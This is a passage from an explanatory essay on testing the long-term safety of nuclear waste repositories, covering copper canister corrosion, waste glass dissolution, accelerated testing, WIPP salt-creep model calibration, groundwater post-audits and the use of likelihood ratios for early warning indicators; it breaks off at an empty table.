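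SSM replied that parcels left for one or six years had lost about as much copper as those left for twenty, so most of the corrosion must have happened early. SSM's consultants, Galson Sciences, accepted that nobody could say for certain when the oxygen ran out and that other interpretations were possible, but they found no evidence that SKB's was wrong.

The critics had found a real gap, because nobody monitored the oxygen-related chemistry around the copper during the test. Johansson and colleagues agree that LOT cannot show whether water alone corrodes copper, since trapped air could have caused a loss of the same size. MKG's request for new, simpler parcels that would measure when the oxygen disappears seems sensible.

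The canister's lifetime, though, depends more on whether the corrosion continued than on whether oxygen was present. Even if the critics are right and all of it happened without oxygen, the twenty-year coupons lost at most 1.3 micrometres, so the corrosion either stopped or was very slow. If it continued at that average rate, it would take more than 700,000 years to get through the canister wall.

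The hot pipes are harder to explain. The hottest part of the pipe lost up to 9.6 micrometres in the six-year parcel and up to 13.8 in the hotter of the twenty-year parcels. If these were measurements of the same pipe at different times, it would have lost 4.2 micrometres in about 14 years, or 0.3 a year, giving a wall life of about 165,000 years. MKG asked why the older pipe had lost more if both had started with the same amount of oxygen. Johansson and colleagues point out that the clay around the hottest part took four to six years to reach its final pressure in the twenty-year parcel, but less than two to become saturated in the six-year parcel. Air may therefore have reached the older pipe for longer, but two pipes are not enough to tell whether this is the reason.

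A margin of 0.3 against 0.5 micrometres a year would be uncomfortable for a real canister, but those parts of the pipe were at about 100 to 120°C. In the 90°C parcel, the hottest part lost at most 4.8 micrometres in twenty years, or 0.24 a year, even if trapped air caused none of the loss.

Milkas, another environmental group, told SSM that canisters could start to leak after 100 years. Uniform corrosion would have to remove 500 micrometres a year to cause a leak that soon, about 700 times the average rate on the hottest pipe. A canister could fail that early only if the damage was concentrated in a few places, or if the copper cracked.

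### Pits, cracks and the court's questions

The average depth of corrosion can conceal much deeper pits. Johansson and colleagues found pits up to 25 micrometres deep on the LOT pipes. A pit on a coupon measured 57 micrometres after cleaning, but nobody had examined the surfaces before the experiment, and freshly machined copper can have defects just as deep. The Swiss FEBEX experiment produced a more worrying pit, about 100 micrometres deep after nearly 18 years. If it kept deepening at the same rate, it would go through a canister wall in about 9,000 years.

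SKB again answers that pits caused by oxygen stop growing when the oxygen is gone. Its models predict that the vast majority of pits will stay under 200 micrometres, with a small chance of one reaching about a millimetre. Szakálos and Leygraf expected pits of about 100 micrometres on the hottest parts of the pipes, and corrosion of half a millimetre to a millimetre on the copper plates at the bottom. Their complaint that SKB had not cut cross-sections there was fair, because their theory made its most distinctive prediction about those places. SKB had taken its sections from a cooler part of the pipe.

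By then the dispute had reached Sweden's Land and Environment Court, which in January 2018 asked for more information on five issues: corrosion in oxygen-free water, pitting caused by sulphide, cracking under stress in the presence of sulphide, embrittlement by hydrogen, and the effect of radiation on the other kinds of damage. SKB stepped up its work on these issues and replied in 2019. Scully and Hicks (2019) assessed the reply in *Review Assignment for the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority*. In September 2019, SSM told the government that SKB had answered the court's questions satisfactorily. The government approved the repository in January 2022.

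LOT contributed little to this. SSM wrote that the parcels added no explicit new information on any of the five issues. The evidence on sulphide came from experiments in which researchers added it in controlled amounts. According to Strömberg and colleagues, none of these had produced anything resembling a stress crack at concentrations below a thousandth of a mole per litre, which is a hundred times the top of the range for Forsmark.

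The two sides also disagreed about how much certainty a decision needs. MKG wanted all the uncertainties resolved before the government decided. Strömberg and colleagues write that SSM asked only how far each kind of damage could go and whether it would matter, not whether it could be ruled out. As an extreme case, they assumed that all the canisters had already failed when the repository closed, leaving only the clay and rock. The highest annual dose was close to natural background radiation but about a hundred times the legal limit, so SKB's safety claim does need most canisters to last.

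In 2024, SKB retrieved one of the heated canisters from its full-scale trial at Äspö after 23 years. Meroufel, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined six samples from it in *Analysis of copper samples from the canister in deposition hole 4*. They found a patchy corrosion layer about 3 micrometres thick and very little local damage. One sample contained about two parts per million of hydrogen, compared with about 0.4 in unused canister copper, and they could not explain why. High hydrogen readings on the LOT pipes had disappeared when researchers filed away the surface. Hydrogen embrittlement was on the court's list, so the new reading deserves the follow-up that Meroufel and colleagues suggest.

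They also ruled out sulphur compounds in the corrosion layer. So after 23 years underground, this canister apparently still showed the effects of its first years, when there was air around it. In *Rock Solid*, a critical review of the scientific literature on repositories, Wallace (2025) still counts the corrosion rate of copper as disputed. The average losses at Äspö do not support the most alarming claims, but they cannot confirm SKB's long-term rate either, because sulphide has not yet been the main cause of corrosion in any of the tests.

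### Glass that starts to dissolve faster again

The forecast for copper assumes that a fast process becomes slow and stays slow. Nuclear waste glass gives us a reason to doubt that it will stay slow. Some countries reprocess their spent fuel, which leaves a highly radioactive liquid that they often turn into borosilicate glass (Birkholzer, Houseworth and Tsang, *Geologic Disposal of High-Level Radioactive Waste*).

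In fresh water at 90°C, a typical waste glass dissolves at about one gram per square metre a day, or about 130 micrometres a year. As silicon from the glass builds up in the water, the glass dissolves more slowly. A porous gel layer also forms on the surface and hinders the exchange between water and glass. The rate can then fall to roughly a ten-thousandth of its starting value and level off. A glass cylinder with a radius of 20 centimetres would last about 1,500 years at the starting rate and 15 million years at the lower one. Cracks shorten both lifetimes by letting water reach more of the glass.

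In some tests, however, the glass begins to dissolve quickly again after a long period of slow dissolution, which specialists call resumption of alteration. The usual trigger is the growth of zeolites, crystals made largely of aluminium, silicon and oxygen. As they grow, they take aluminium and silicon out of the water. The gel then dissolves and replaces them, so the glass loses its protection. Calcium silicate minerals can have a similar effect in water that has been in contact with cement.

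Zeolites form most readily in hot, strongly alkaline water. Glass makes the water around it more alkaline by releasing sodium, especially when there is a lot of glass and little water. At 90°C and a pH well above 10, the corrosion rate may rise again within days or weeks. In milder water, some glasses take months or years, and others show no change after a decade or more. Much of this delay is the time the first crystals take to form, which is hard to predict. Researchers can shorten the delay by adding zeolite crystals. Such experiments show how the glass behaves once zeolites are present, but not how long zeolites would take to form in a repository.

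Suppose two glasses both dissolve at a ten-thousandth of the starting rate, but in one of them, zeolites appear after 1,000 years and raise the rate to a tenth of its starting value. After 50 years, each glass has lost about 0.7 micrometres, and researchers could not tell them apart by measuring thickness. Yet the cylinder of glass that forms zeolites will be gone in about 16,000 years, while the other will last for millions. This is another kind of wear-out failure. To rule it out, researchers would have to show that zeolites cannot form in the repository's water, or that they grow too slowly to matter.

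### Heating a test to save time

Most chemical reactions speed up when they get hotter, so engineers often heat a sample to fit many years of ageing into a short test. They calculate the gain with the Arrhenius formula, in which the rate k of a reaction depends on temperature:

k = A × e^(−E/RT)

Here T is the temperature in kelvin, R is the gas constant (8.314 joules per mole per kelvin), and A is a constant for the reaction. E is the activation energy, roughly the energy that the molecules need in order to react. Dividing the rate at a high temperature T₂ by the rate at a lower one T₁ removes A:

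speed-up = e^[(E/R) × (1/T₁ − 1/T₂)]

With an assumed activation energy of 50 kilojoules per mole, heating from 90°C to 130°C speeds up a reaction about fivefold, so a twenty-year test at 130°C would represent about a century at 90°C. The same test would represent a much longer period in rock at 15°C, but an error in the activation energy would also distort that estimate more.

| Activation energy | Speed-up from 90°C to 130°C | Speed-up from 15°C to 130°C |
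|---|---|---|
| 30 kJ/mol | 2.7 times | 36 times |
| 50 kJ/mol | 5.2 times | 385 times |
| 80 kJ/mol | 14 times | 13,700 times |

Depending on the activation energy, twenty years at 130°C could represent anywhere from about 700 to more than 270,000 years at 15°C. An engineer who does not know the activation energy well therefore cannot use such a test to estimate a lifetime with any precision.

The formula also assumes that the same reaction controls the rate at both temperatures. Suppose the main reaction has an activation energy of 80 kilojoules per mole, and a side reaction with an activation energy of 30 does only 2% as much damage at 90°C. Cooling slows the main reaction much more, so at 15°C the side reaction would do about one and a half times as much damage as the main one, although a tester working at 90°C could easily have missed it. Running tests at several temperatures helps,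 because a change in the controlling reaction usually shows up as a bend in a plot of the logarithm of the rate against 1/T, but only if the bend falls within the range tested.

LOT is an example of how heating can mislead. SSM explains that SKB ran some parcels hotter to speed up chemical reactions and so, in theory, represent a longer part of the repository's life. The pipes corroded much more where they were hot. Johansson and colleagues fitted a curve to the losses, which rise by about half for every ten degrees. An engineer could easily calculate an activation energy of about 40 kilojoules per mole from that curve and use it to convert twenty hot years into centuries.

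That would be a mistake if SKB's account is correct. SKB says that oxygen moved through the air gap towards the hot end of the pipe, where it reacted faster, leaving less for the cold end. Heat determined where the copper corroded and how soon the oxygen ran out, but not how much oxygen there was. Corrosion of the coupons, which sat inside the clay and away from the gap, hardly varied with temperature. Once the oxygen had gone, further heating could not show how centuries of exposure to sulphide would affect the copper.

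Testers can also speed up degradation by increasing the concentration of the damaging substance, but this can change the process too. Strömberg and colleagues report that at high sulphide levels, copper may develop a dense film that allows a particular kind of pitting. SKB expects the film at lower levels to be too porous for this. In a separate experiment for SSM, pure copper did form a protective film at lower levels and showed a tendency to pit, but the phosphorus-containing copper that SKB plans to use showed no such tendency. So an accelerated test may produce damage that would never happen in the repository, and the grade of copper can matter as much as the acceleration.

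### Old copper and old glass

Some materials have been in the ground or under the sea for far longer than any laboratory test could run. Researchers call them natural or archaeological analogues. A bronze cannon from the Swedish warship *Kronan*, which sank in 1676, lay partly buried in clay on the Baltic seabed for about 300 years and corroded at well under a micrometre a year. At Littleham Cove in Devon, thin sheets of natural copper have survived in mudstone for more than 170 million years, although some of the metal has corroded. Johansson and colleagues note that SKB has also used studies of archaeological objects to estimate pitting.

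These finds show that copper can last for a very long time in the right surroundings, but not how often it does, because copper that corroded away leaves little or nothing to find. For example, suppose 1,000 bronze bowls are buried, each with a wall one millimetre thick. Half corrode at 0.1 micrometres a year and half at one micrometre a year. After 2,000 years, the faster-corroding half will have corroded away. An archaeologist who digs up the rest will measure an average rate of 0.1 micrometres a year, although the average for all the bowls was 0.55.

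This bias matters most for thin, old objects, because an object can still have metal left only if it corroded more slowly than its thickness divided by its age. For a bowl one millimetre thick and 3,000 years old, that limit is 0.33 micrometres a year. A canister needs a rate below 0.5, so every surviving bowl of that kind meets the canister's requirement, and finding more of them would add no evidence about the average rate. The *Kronan* cannon is much better evidence, because divers could have found it even if it had corroded much faster. Its wall was five centimetres thick, so it could have corroded at more than 100 micrometres a year for 300 years and still had metal left.

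Even so, one cannon is little evidence of how corrosion rates vary from place to place. Archaeologists can judge this variation better when they know what was originally there, for instance from a ship's inventory, or when the losses remain visible. At Inchtuthil in Scotland, Roman soldiers buried more than 800,000 iron nails when they abandoned their fortress. The nails on the outside of the heap rusted into a solid crust, and many of those in the middle survived in good condition. Someone who saw only the well-preserved nails would greatly underestimate how much iron corrodes in that soil.

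Analogues also differ from repository materials and conditions. Bronze contains tin, the Baltic seabed is cold, and no ancient object has spent centuries next to hot, radioactive fuel. Basaltic volcanic glass is closer to waste glass in its silica content but has almost no boron. Some of it has survived for millions of years, while in other places it has turned largely into clay and zeolites, which confirms that zeolites can grow on glass in nature. But the thickness of an altered layer gives only the total change, so it is hard to tell whether the glass dissolved steadily or in a late burst. The LOT coupons have the same problem over a much shorter time.

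An analogue is most useful when researchers can use it to test a calculation. Blocks of Roman glass from a shipwreck near the Embiez islands, off southern France, spent about 1,800 years in seawater. They had cracked as they cooled, much as waste glass does. Researchers measured how fast similar glass dissolves in short laboratory tests, then used those rates to model how much the blocks should have altered. The results agreed well with the real blocks, including the thin altered layers deep inside narrow cracks, where water hardly moved. This comparison tested the model over a far longer period than any laboratory test, but only in cool seawater. It could not show how zeolites would affect waste glass in hot, alkaline groundwater.

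## When model predictions are checked against early observations

Waste programmes can test a calculation by predicting what their instruments will record over the next few years and then comparing the predictions with the readings. Such comparisons are a large part of performance confirmation. How much a good match proves depends on how the modellers obtained it. They usually calibrate a model first by adjusting its parameters until it reproduces existing observations. A calibrated model can fit those observations almost perfectly and still misrepresent how the system works.

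### Room D

The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP) holds long-lived waste from the American nuclear weapons programme in beds of rock salt about 650 metres below south-eastern New Mexico. Salt under uneven pressure creeps, or slowly changes shape, so rooms dug into it close. According to the National Research Council's *Creep Behavior of WIPP Salt* (1996), the salt eventually flows around the waste drums and seals them in. The designers therefore need to know how fast it creeps.

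Miners dug Room D in March 1984 as an experiment. *Reinvestigation into Closure Predictions of Room D* (Reedlunn, 2016) describes a tunnel 5.5 metres wide and high and 93 metres long, a shape that made it easy to simulate. A room in salt closes fastest just after excavation, so staff began measuring at each station within half an hour of the cutting machine passing it, and continued for almost eight years. A twin tunnel, Room B, closed almost identically for 354 days, until staff turned on heaters there. The measurements were therefore repeatable, so any large mismatch between prediction and measurement would have to come from the model.

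In 1983 the Department of Energy, its contractors and Sandia National Laboratories agreed on a reference description of the rock layers and their properties. Analysts had to justify any departure from it. The first published simulation of Room D appeared in 1986, after the measurements had begun, but it used the 1983 description, so nobody had tuned it to fit them. After 50 days the floor and ceiling had moved toward each other 8.4 times as far as in the simulation, and after 500 days about 4.5 times as far.

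### Adjusting the model

Munson and colleagues at Sandia looked for the cause. They first tried making the simulated salt 12.5 times less stiff than laboratory samples. They had chosen that figure to match another tunnel, the South Drift, so its reasonable results for Room D were in effect a successful test on a second tunnel. They rejected the softened model anyway because no laboratory test supported such soft salt.

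In 1989 they made six changes instead. One was to switch to a different standard formula for combining the pressures from several directions into a single stress. The two formulas differ by at most 15.5%, but the creep rate rises with about the fifth power of the stress, so the switch could double it. They also halved the friction on the thin clay seams between layers and left out the layers of anhydrite, a stronger mineral. They reclassified nearly all the clean salt as clay-bearing salt, which had crept more in tests, based on a visual inspection of drill cores from the 15 metres above and below the room.

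The other two changes raised the limits on how far each kind of salt creeps in the early phase, before it settles to a steady rate. For clay-bearing salt, Munson and colleagues set the limit above all five of their laboratory measurements because the samples came from tunnel walls and had already undergone some of their early creep. They had no fresh samples with which to measure how much, so their data did not determine the limit. They themselves called the friction "a free parameter", and Reedlunn considers the creep limit for clay-bearing salt to be another.

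The new simulation matched the vertical closure to within about 2%. Munson and colleagues wrote that, given what they did not know about friction and early creep, this was "better than could be expected". They then simulated six other experiments at WIPP with the same changes, including more rooms, a shaft and a borehole, and again came close to the measurements. In 1996 the National Research Council, an arm of the American national academies, reported that early predictions had been three to six times too low but that most were now within about 10%. It described the predictions as coming from small-scale laboratory tests and did not mention the free parameters.

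### What the fit depended on

About 25 years after the adjustments, American and German researchers agreed to test their salt models against Room D, using only laboratory measurements to set the parameters. Reedlunn, of Sandia, started from a recreation of the 1989 simulation in modern software and examined its assumptions. He continued the work in *Joint Project III on the Comparison of Constitutive Models* (Reedlunn, 2018). Several choices had large effects.

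| Choice in the simulation | Effect on vertical closure |
|---|---|
| Treating most of the salt as clay-bearing instead of clean | 81% more after 3.7 years |
| Including the anhydrite layers | about 20% less after 3.7 years |
| Preventing the layers from sliding along the clay seams | 27% less after 3.7 years |
| Simulating 400 metres of rock in each direction instead of about 50 | 25% less after 7.8 years |

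When several choices have effects this large, many combinations of them can reproduce the same measurements. Errors can also cancel. Putting the anhydrite back reduced the simulated closure by a fifth, but the simulation had also divided the rock into blocks that were too large. Correcting this and other numerical errors increased the closure by about as much, so the simulation agreed with the measurements again.

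The size of the simulated volume mattered because a boundary close to the room raises the stress in the salt and makes it creep faster. Reedlunn found that this effect is negligible only if the boundary is at least 200 metres away. When he moved it to 400 metres and kept the 1989 parameters, the real room had closed 1.4 times as far as the simulated one after 7.8 years and was closing 2.3 times as fast. The discrepancy in the rate is more serious, because the total includes the rapid movement of the first weeks and so is a worse guide to what the room will do next.

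Laboratories in Germany meanwhile tested new salt samples that WIPP staff had drilled in 2013. Clean and clay-bearing salt crept almost identically, which undermined one of the most influential changes of 1989. Earlier tests had found a difference, and nobody knows why the results conflict. Moisture may partly explain it, because the laboratory that ran the earlier tests had sealed its clay-bearing samples against the air but not its clean ones.

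With the larger volume and parameters taken only from the new tests, the simulation under-predicted the closure after 7.8 years by a factor of 3.6 and the closure rate by a factor of 4.9. The model was about as far from the measurements as in 1986.

### Creep at low stress

Most of the missing closure came from salt that the model had treated as almost motionless. In the standard description of steady creep, the rate depends on stress as follows:

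creep rate = constant × (stress)^n

Stress here means roughly the difference between the largest and smallest pressures on the salt from different directions. It is highest near the room and falls with distance. Above about 8 megapascals (80 times atmospheric pressure), the new tests gave an exponent n of about 5.4, so halving the stress slows the creep about fortyfold. At lower stresses the creep rate fell much less steeply, so Reedlunn added a second term with an n of about 1.6, for which halving the stress slows the creep only threefold.

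The table shows the yearly deformation of salt at 27°C, the temperature in the simulations, calculated from his parameters before and after this change.

| Stress | Without low-stress creep | With low-stress creep |
|---|---|---|
| 10 MPa | 3,000 µm per metre | 2,800 µm per metre |
| 4 MPa | 22 µm per metre | 190 µm per metre |
| 2 MPa | 0.5 µm per metre | 61 µm per metre |

The versions of the model with and without low-stress creep nearly agree at 10 megapascals, so tests at high stress could not have distinguished them. At 2 megapascals they differ by a factor of more than 100. The movements are tiny, but they add up across the salt around Room D, nearly all of which is below 8 megapascals. Fifty metres of salt at 2 megapascals would shorten by about 3 millimetres a year with low-stress creep and by about 0.03 millimetres a year without it. Adding low-stress creep to the model cut the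 error in the predicted closure from a factor of 3.6 to 1.4, and the error in the closure rate from a factor of 4.9 to 1.2.

Low stresses become even more important later, because the waste starts to resist as the room closes around it, and the stress that drives the creep falls. The National Research Council noted that over geological time salt behaves like a fluid and keeps creeping until the pressure is the same in every direction. A creep law that works at high stress may therefore describe the salt near a newly dug room well but be badly wrong about the final stages of sealing.

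The Council used such a law to estimate how long a borehole drilled into the repository would stay open. It estimated that an empty borehole would close in 100 to 200 years, but that one full of brine would take 3,700 to 7,400 years because the brine would support its walls. At the repository's depth, the stress closing a brine-filled hole would be about 8.5 megapascals, which is close to where the steep law stops fitting the data, and the stress would be even lower in the salt farther from the hole. A brine-filled hole would therefore probably close sooner than the Council estimated.

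Reedlunn's new law also has gaps. At high stress, salt deforms mainly because defects move through its crystals. Van Oosterhout, Hangx and Spiers (2022), in *A threshold stress for pressure solution creep in rock salt*, expect a different process to dominate at low stress, where salt dissolves at points where grains press together and crystallises again where the pressure is lower. This requires fluid between the grains, and it is uncertain whether the fluid stays connected at low stress. If the process stops below some threshold, Reedlunn's law will predict too much creep there. The low-stress tests were also all run at 60°C, so he had to assume how much slower the creep would be in the cooler room.

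The original error was on the safe side for containment, because faster closure generally seals the waste in sooner. The National Research Council therefore regarded slightly low predictions of the closure rate as conservative. But they were not conservative for people working underground, who need to know how long a room will be safe to enter.

*A reinvestigation into Munson's model for room closure in bedded rock salt* (2022) presents a later version of the model that again comes close to the measurements. After 5.7 years, its vertical closure rate is too low by a factor of 1.08 and its horizontal rate too high by a factor of 1.15, averaged over three experiments. It is fair to ask whether this repeats what happened in 1989, because the researchers knew the measurements when they decided what to improve. Reedlunn had started from a list of seven possible causes of the gap between the model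 and the measurements, and working through such a list until the gap closes is a mild form of fitting.

Still, the new agreement is better evidence than the old one, because the parameters came from laboratory tests as far as possible and Reedlunn kept changes that worsened the match. Two such changes were moving the boundary farther away and adopting a new formula for combining stresses. He fitted the formula to tests on hollow cylinders of salt, and it raised the error in the closure from a factor of 1.4 to 1.5.

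### Groundwater forecasts, years later

Room D was a simple tunnel with excellent instruments, but groundwater forecasts are closer to what most repositories need, because waste would escape mainly through water. Hydrologists sometimes check an old forecast against what happened, which they call a post-audit.

Konikow (1986), in *Predictive accuracy of a ground-water model*, checked a model's forecast of how far pumping would lower the water table in two river basins in central Arizona. The model was calibrated with about 40 years of data, from 1923 to 1964, and the forecast covered the next ten years. This was a favourable case, since the record was four times as long as the forecast. A repository monitored for 50 years that has to last 100,000 years needs a forecast 2,000 times as long as the record.

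Konikow compared the forecast with measurements from 77 wells and found little correlation between the two. On average, the predicted fall was 22 metres too large. The modeller had assumed the wrong amount of pumping, which could account for the average error. But the errors also varied between wells, with a standard deviation of 14 metres, and this variation did not correlate with the errors in assumed pumping. Konikow suspected that the model had other faults, such as treating a three-dimensional aquifer as two-dimensional or ignoring that the land sank as water was removed.

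A forecast for the Blue River Basin in Nebraska seemed to do much better. In 1965, modellers predicted how far the water table would fall by 1982, and the measured falls were roughly similar in size, according to the U.S. Geological Survey's *Refinement of Ground-Water System Understanding Through Time*. But farmers had pumped far more water than the modellers expected. Had they known the real amount, the modellers would have predicted a much larger fall than the one that occurred. They had also underestimated how much water the aquifer would release for each metre of fall, and apparently how much the wells would draw from streams.

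Errors in a model's assumptions can cancel. If an aquifer releases twice as much water per metre as the modellers think, and farmers pump twice as much as they expect, the water table will fall exactly as predicted. Someone who looked only at the water table in 1982 would have trusted the model more, even though the measurements and the pumping records together were evidence against it.

The model of the Sundre aquifer in North Dakota predicted that leakage from the aquifer above would replace 98 to 99% of the water pumped out. *Model Post Audit for the Sundre Aquifer, North Dakota* put the true share at 33%, with another 35 to 53% flowing in sideways through the aquifer itself. Between 1976 and 1998, the water level in observation wells fell by more than 13 metres on average. The post-audit still calls it a good model for the data available at the time. Pusc (1987), in *Hydrogeology and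 Computer Simulation of the Sundre Aquifer System*, had matched a model to water levels up to 1985 and reported that they had stabilised at the pumping rates of the time. But he also warned that a reliable predictive model would require thorough knowledge of processes such as leakage.

A recurring problem in post-audits is that the calibration period was too short or the system was under too little stress during it. Few people were pumping in the Blue River Basin when the modellers calibrated their model, so processes that mattered later had hardly affected the data. *Valid Now. Valid Later?* describes the same problem in Texas, where several regional models worked well but gave unrealistic results when users simulated heavier pumping than the aquifers had ever undergone.

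These cases exaggerate the problem for repositories in some respects. Much of the error came from guesses about how much water people would pump, and programmes choose repository sites partly because little water moves through them and few people would want to drill there. A safety assessment also needs to show only that doses stay below a limit, not to predict the water level in each well, so a rather inaccurate model can sometimes be good enough. But better pumping figures would not have fixed the Sundre model, because it was wrong about where the water came from.

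### Surprises

Hydrologists would say that the Sundre modellers had the wrong conceptual model. A conceptual model is the modellers' choice, before they fit any equation, of which processes and structures matter. Bredehoeft (2005), in *The conceptualization model problem*, defines a surprise as new data that invalidate the prevailing conceptual model. He estimates, from what he calls limited data, that surprises occur in 20 to 30% of model analyses.

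The estimate is rough, and it is unclear how well it applies to repositories. Programmes such as the Swedish one have studied their sites for decades, far more thoroughly than most towns study their aquifers, which should make surprises rarer. A surprise can also be harmless or even welcome, as faster closure was at WIPP. But Bredehoeft could count only surprises that someone had already discovered, and he thought uncertainty about the conceptual model was worse for long-term predictions. Even a 5% chance of a surprise would be far above the 1% doubt that accounted for most of the risk in Bishop and colleagues' example.

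Calibration gives little protection against errors in a model's structure, because it pushes the parameters towards values that compensate for those errors. Enemark, Peeters and colleagues (2019), in *Hydrogeological conceptual model building and testing*, warn that such values are especially troublesome when the forecast covers a longer period than the calibration data or involves different stresses. The model may fit well over the years of observation because two errors cancel, then fail when one grows faster than the other.

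A model with enough free parameters can fit its data almost automatically. The editorial *Groundwater modeling fantasies* describes a student who gave nearly every measurement point its own region with its own parameter value. His model reproduced all his data, but the editorial expresses doubt that he had found the true properties of the ground. It blames automatic calibration software for making this approach common in industry.

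### The argument over validation

In the 1980s and early 1990s, nuclear waste agencies often spoke of validating their models. The U.S. Department of Energy defined validation as determining that a model "indeed reflects the behavior of the real world". Konikow and Bredehoeft (1992), in *Ground-water models cannot be validated*, wanted to abandon the term. They argued that a groundwater model is a scientific hypothesis, which people can test and sometimes refute but never prove. One of their examples was a model of bedded salt in New Mexico, the type of rock that surrounds WIPP.

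Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argued in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* that a match with the data does not prove a model correct, because an incorrect model might match too. Suppose a colleague says she will stay at home and work if it rains. Finding her at home working does not prove that it is raining, because she may have stayed in for another reason. They added that proof is possible only in a closed system, such as a piece of mathematics, where nothing outside the stated assumptions can affect the result. Models of the ground are never closed, because they depend on incomplete measurements and on assumptions about what lies between the boreholes.

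Oreskes and colleagues also criticised the common practice of calibrating a model on half of the data and then "verifying" it on the other half. The model usually fits the second half poorly at first, so the modellers adjust it again. They have then used all the data for calibration and have none left for a test. Oreskes and colleagues called the result "forced empirical adequacy", and asked readers to imagine how differently the public would react to that phrase than to "verified".

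Some researchers used "validation" to mean something weaker than proof. In a 1991 report on repository models, Davis and colleagues at Sandia had already accepted that a model could never be validated, but they kept the word for the process of building confidence in it. They asked only that a model be adequate for its purpose, which here was to show compliance with regulations. Oreskes and colleagues found this use of the word almost incomprehensible, and pointed out that it left open whether the regulations themselves were adequate. They were more sympathetic to the French hydrologists de Marsily, Combes and Goblet, whom they called commendably honest for wanting "engineering confidence" rather than certainty.

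Reedlunn takes a similar position. For engineering work, he considers it acceptable to adjust a model to underground measurements, especially if it then matches other experiments without further adjustment. But he thinks predictions from laboratory data alone deserve more confidence, and will be necessary for a new repository in a different place, where there are no measurements like Room D's to adjust to.

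Another option is to use a pessimistic model instead of an accurate one. If the calculated dose is acceptable under assumptions that are worse than reality, the details may not matter. Enemark and colleagues see the appeal but note that an assumption may be pessimistic for one question and not for another. In Room D, for example, slow closure is the cautious assumption for containment but not for the safety of the miners.

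The critics were right to object to the word "validated", but their logical argument proves less than it seems to, because it applies to every scientific claim about the world, including those people sensibly rely on when they cross a bridge. Oreskes and colleagues accept that evidence can support a model to some degree, and that more numerous and varied observations support it better. Their more damaging evidence is a review of five post-audits, in which none of the models had accurately predicted the future. Five is a small number, but that record is still a reason to doubt such predictions.

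### When agreement is informative

A match is strong evidence for a model only if a wrong model would probably not have produced it. A wrong model is more likely to fail if the modellers fix its prediction before they see the measurements. The simulation that kept to the 1983 description could fail, and when it did, Sandia learned that something important was missing. Sandia learned much less from the 2% match of 1989, because its modellers had changed the model after seeing the measurements. The later matches with other rooms fall somewhere in between. Munson and colleagues did not retune the model for each room, but all the experiments were in the same salt and covered only the first years after excavation, so they could share the same errors. Modellers can avoid some of this ambiguity by publishing a forecast and not revising it, and AI developers can do the same before they release a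 model.

Fixing a prediction in advance helps test a model only if another plausible model predicts something different. The measurements from Room D could not distinguish the model with softened salt from the one with the six changes of 1989, because both roughly matched the measurements. They can distinguish models with and without low-stress creep, whose predictions of the room's closure differ by a factor of about 2.6, but only if laboratory tests have fixed the other parameters. If modellers can also adjust the friction and the early creep, they can make up much of that difference, and even eight years of careful measurements can then do little to show which model is right.

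Enemark and colleagues recommend developing several conceptual models in parallel and dropping those that new data contradict. Modellers then have to work out which measurement would distinguish between the remaining models. Modellers who have agreed on a single model may be reluctant to change its basic structure, because that often means rebuilding the whole simulation. Using several models does not rule out surprises, since nobody can list every possibility and the correct model may be missing.

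The comparison also has to test the processes that will matter later. Twenty years of copper corrosion at Äspö showed how trapped oxygen behaves but hardly tested the effect of sulphide, and light pumping in Nebraska did not show how the aquifer would respond to heavy pumping. Enemark and colleagues found that hydrologists still struggle to find data that both distinguish between rival models and are relevant to the question they want to answer. The creep tests on WIPP salt did both. Each lasted only a few months, but they showed that salt at low stress creeps much faster than the old law implies.

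## Which early indicators are diagnostic of later failure

Comparing predictions with readings tests a model of a repository, but waste programmes also want to know whether the repository itself has a fault that will cause a failure later. Some faults would change the readings within a few years, while others would leave them normal for centuries, so normal readings would not rule out the slower faults.

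### What a normal reading is worth

Doctors judge the worth of a test result by its likelihood ratio, which Kaur also applied to AI safety tests. For a repository, it compares how probable a reading is in two cases:

likelihood ratio = (chance of the reading if the repository will later fail) / (chance of the reading if it will not)

*The likelihood ratio and its graphical representation* derives a simple way to use it from Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence:

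odds of failure after the reading = odds before × likelihood ratio

The odds of failure are the chance of failure divided by the chance of no failure, so a 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. An indicator is diagnostic if its readings have likelihood ratios far from 1, meaning that they are much more likely, or much less likely, when failure will follow than when it won't.

For example, suppose an engineer thinks there is a 10% chance that her repository has a hidden fault. An abnormal reading appears within 50 years in 80% of faulty repositories and 5% of sound ones. Out of 1,000 repositories like hers, 100 would be faulty and 900 sound. Abnormal readings would appear in 80 of the faulty ones and 45 of the sound ones, so an abnormal reading would raise the chance of a fault to 64%. The other 875 would have only normal readings, and 20 of those would be faulty, so 50 years of normal readings would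 lower the chance of a fault to about 2.3%. The likelihood ratio for that result is 0.21 (20% divided by 95%).

Now suppose the fault has no effect on the readings for the first 1,000 years. Faulty repositories would then give abnormal readings in 5% of cases, just as sound ones do. The likelihood ratio is 1, so a normal reading leaves the chance of a fault at 10%, even if the measurement is repeated every year.

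This has happened in medicine. *Use of Registries in Product Safety Assessment* (2014), from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, cites diethylstilbestrol, a drug once given to pregnant women. It caused some of their daughters to develop rare vaginal cancers as young women. A perfectly run trial that followed only the mothers during pregnancy could have found none of these cancers.

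A repository can have both kinds of fault. If the engineer's 10% combines a 5% chance of a fault that shows early and a 5% chance of one that shows late, a normal reading lowers the total chance of a fault only to 6.3%. Even if the test always detected the early fault, a normal reading would still leave a 5.3% chance.

The two possible results of a test can also differ greatly in strength as evidence. If a radiation detector picked up a leak from a canister, that would be nearly conclusive evidence of a fault. But if only one faulty repository in 1,000 leaked during the monitoring window, a clean reading would lower a 10% chance of a fault only to 9.99%.

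According to *Five Decades of Infusion Testing in Idiopathic Normal-Pressure Hydrocephalus*, likelihood ratios are largely independent of how common a disease is. People who disagree about the chance of a fault can therefore often use the same ratio. Someone who started at 50% in the first example would end at 17% after a normal reading. Hospitals can calculate these ratios by counting patients, but there are no failed deep repositories for spent fuel to count. Engineers must estimate figures like the 80% from experiments and models, so the ratio is only as reliable as their understanding of how the failure would develop.

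### Eight ways a repository could fail

SKB's safety assessment examined three ways a canister could break open: corrosion after the clay has eroded, shearing by an earthquake, and collapse under pressure. Only the first two contributed to the calculated risk, according to *SSM's Evaluation of the Long-Term Safety of the Proposed Repository* (Strömberg and Dverstorp, 2014). The table also includes problems that could weaken the barriers and one that would bypass them. The table's timings for heat, water and rock stress come from simulations of the Swedish and Finnish sites in *Modeling nuclear waste disposal in crystalline rocks at the Forsmark and Olkiluoto* (Rutqvist and Tsang, 2024).

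| Failure mode | What starts it | When | What would come first | Visible within decades? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
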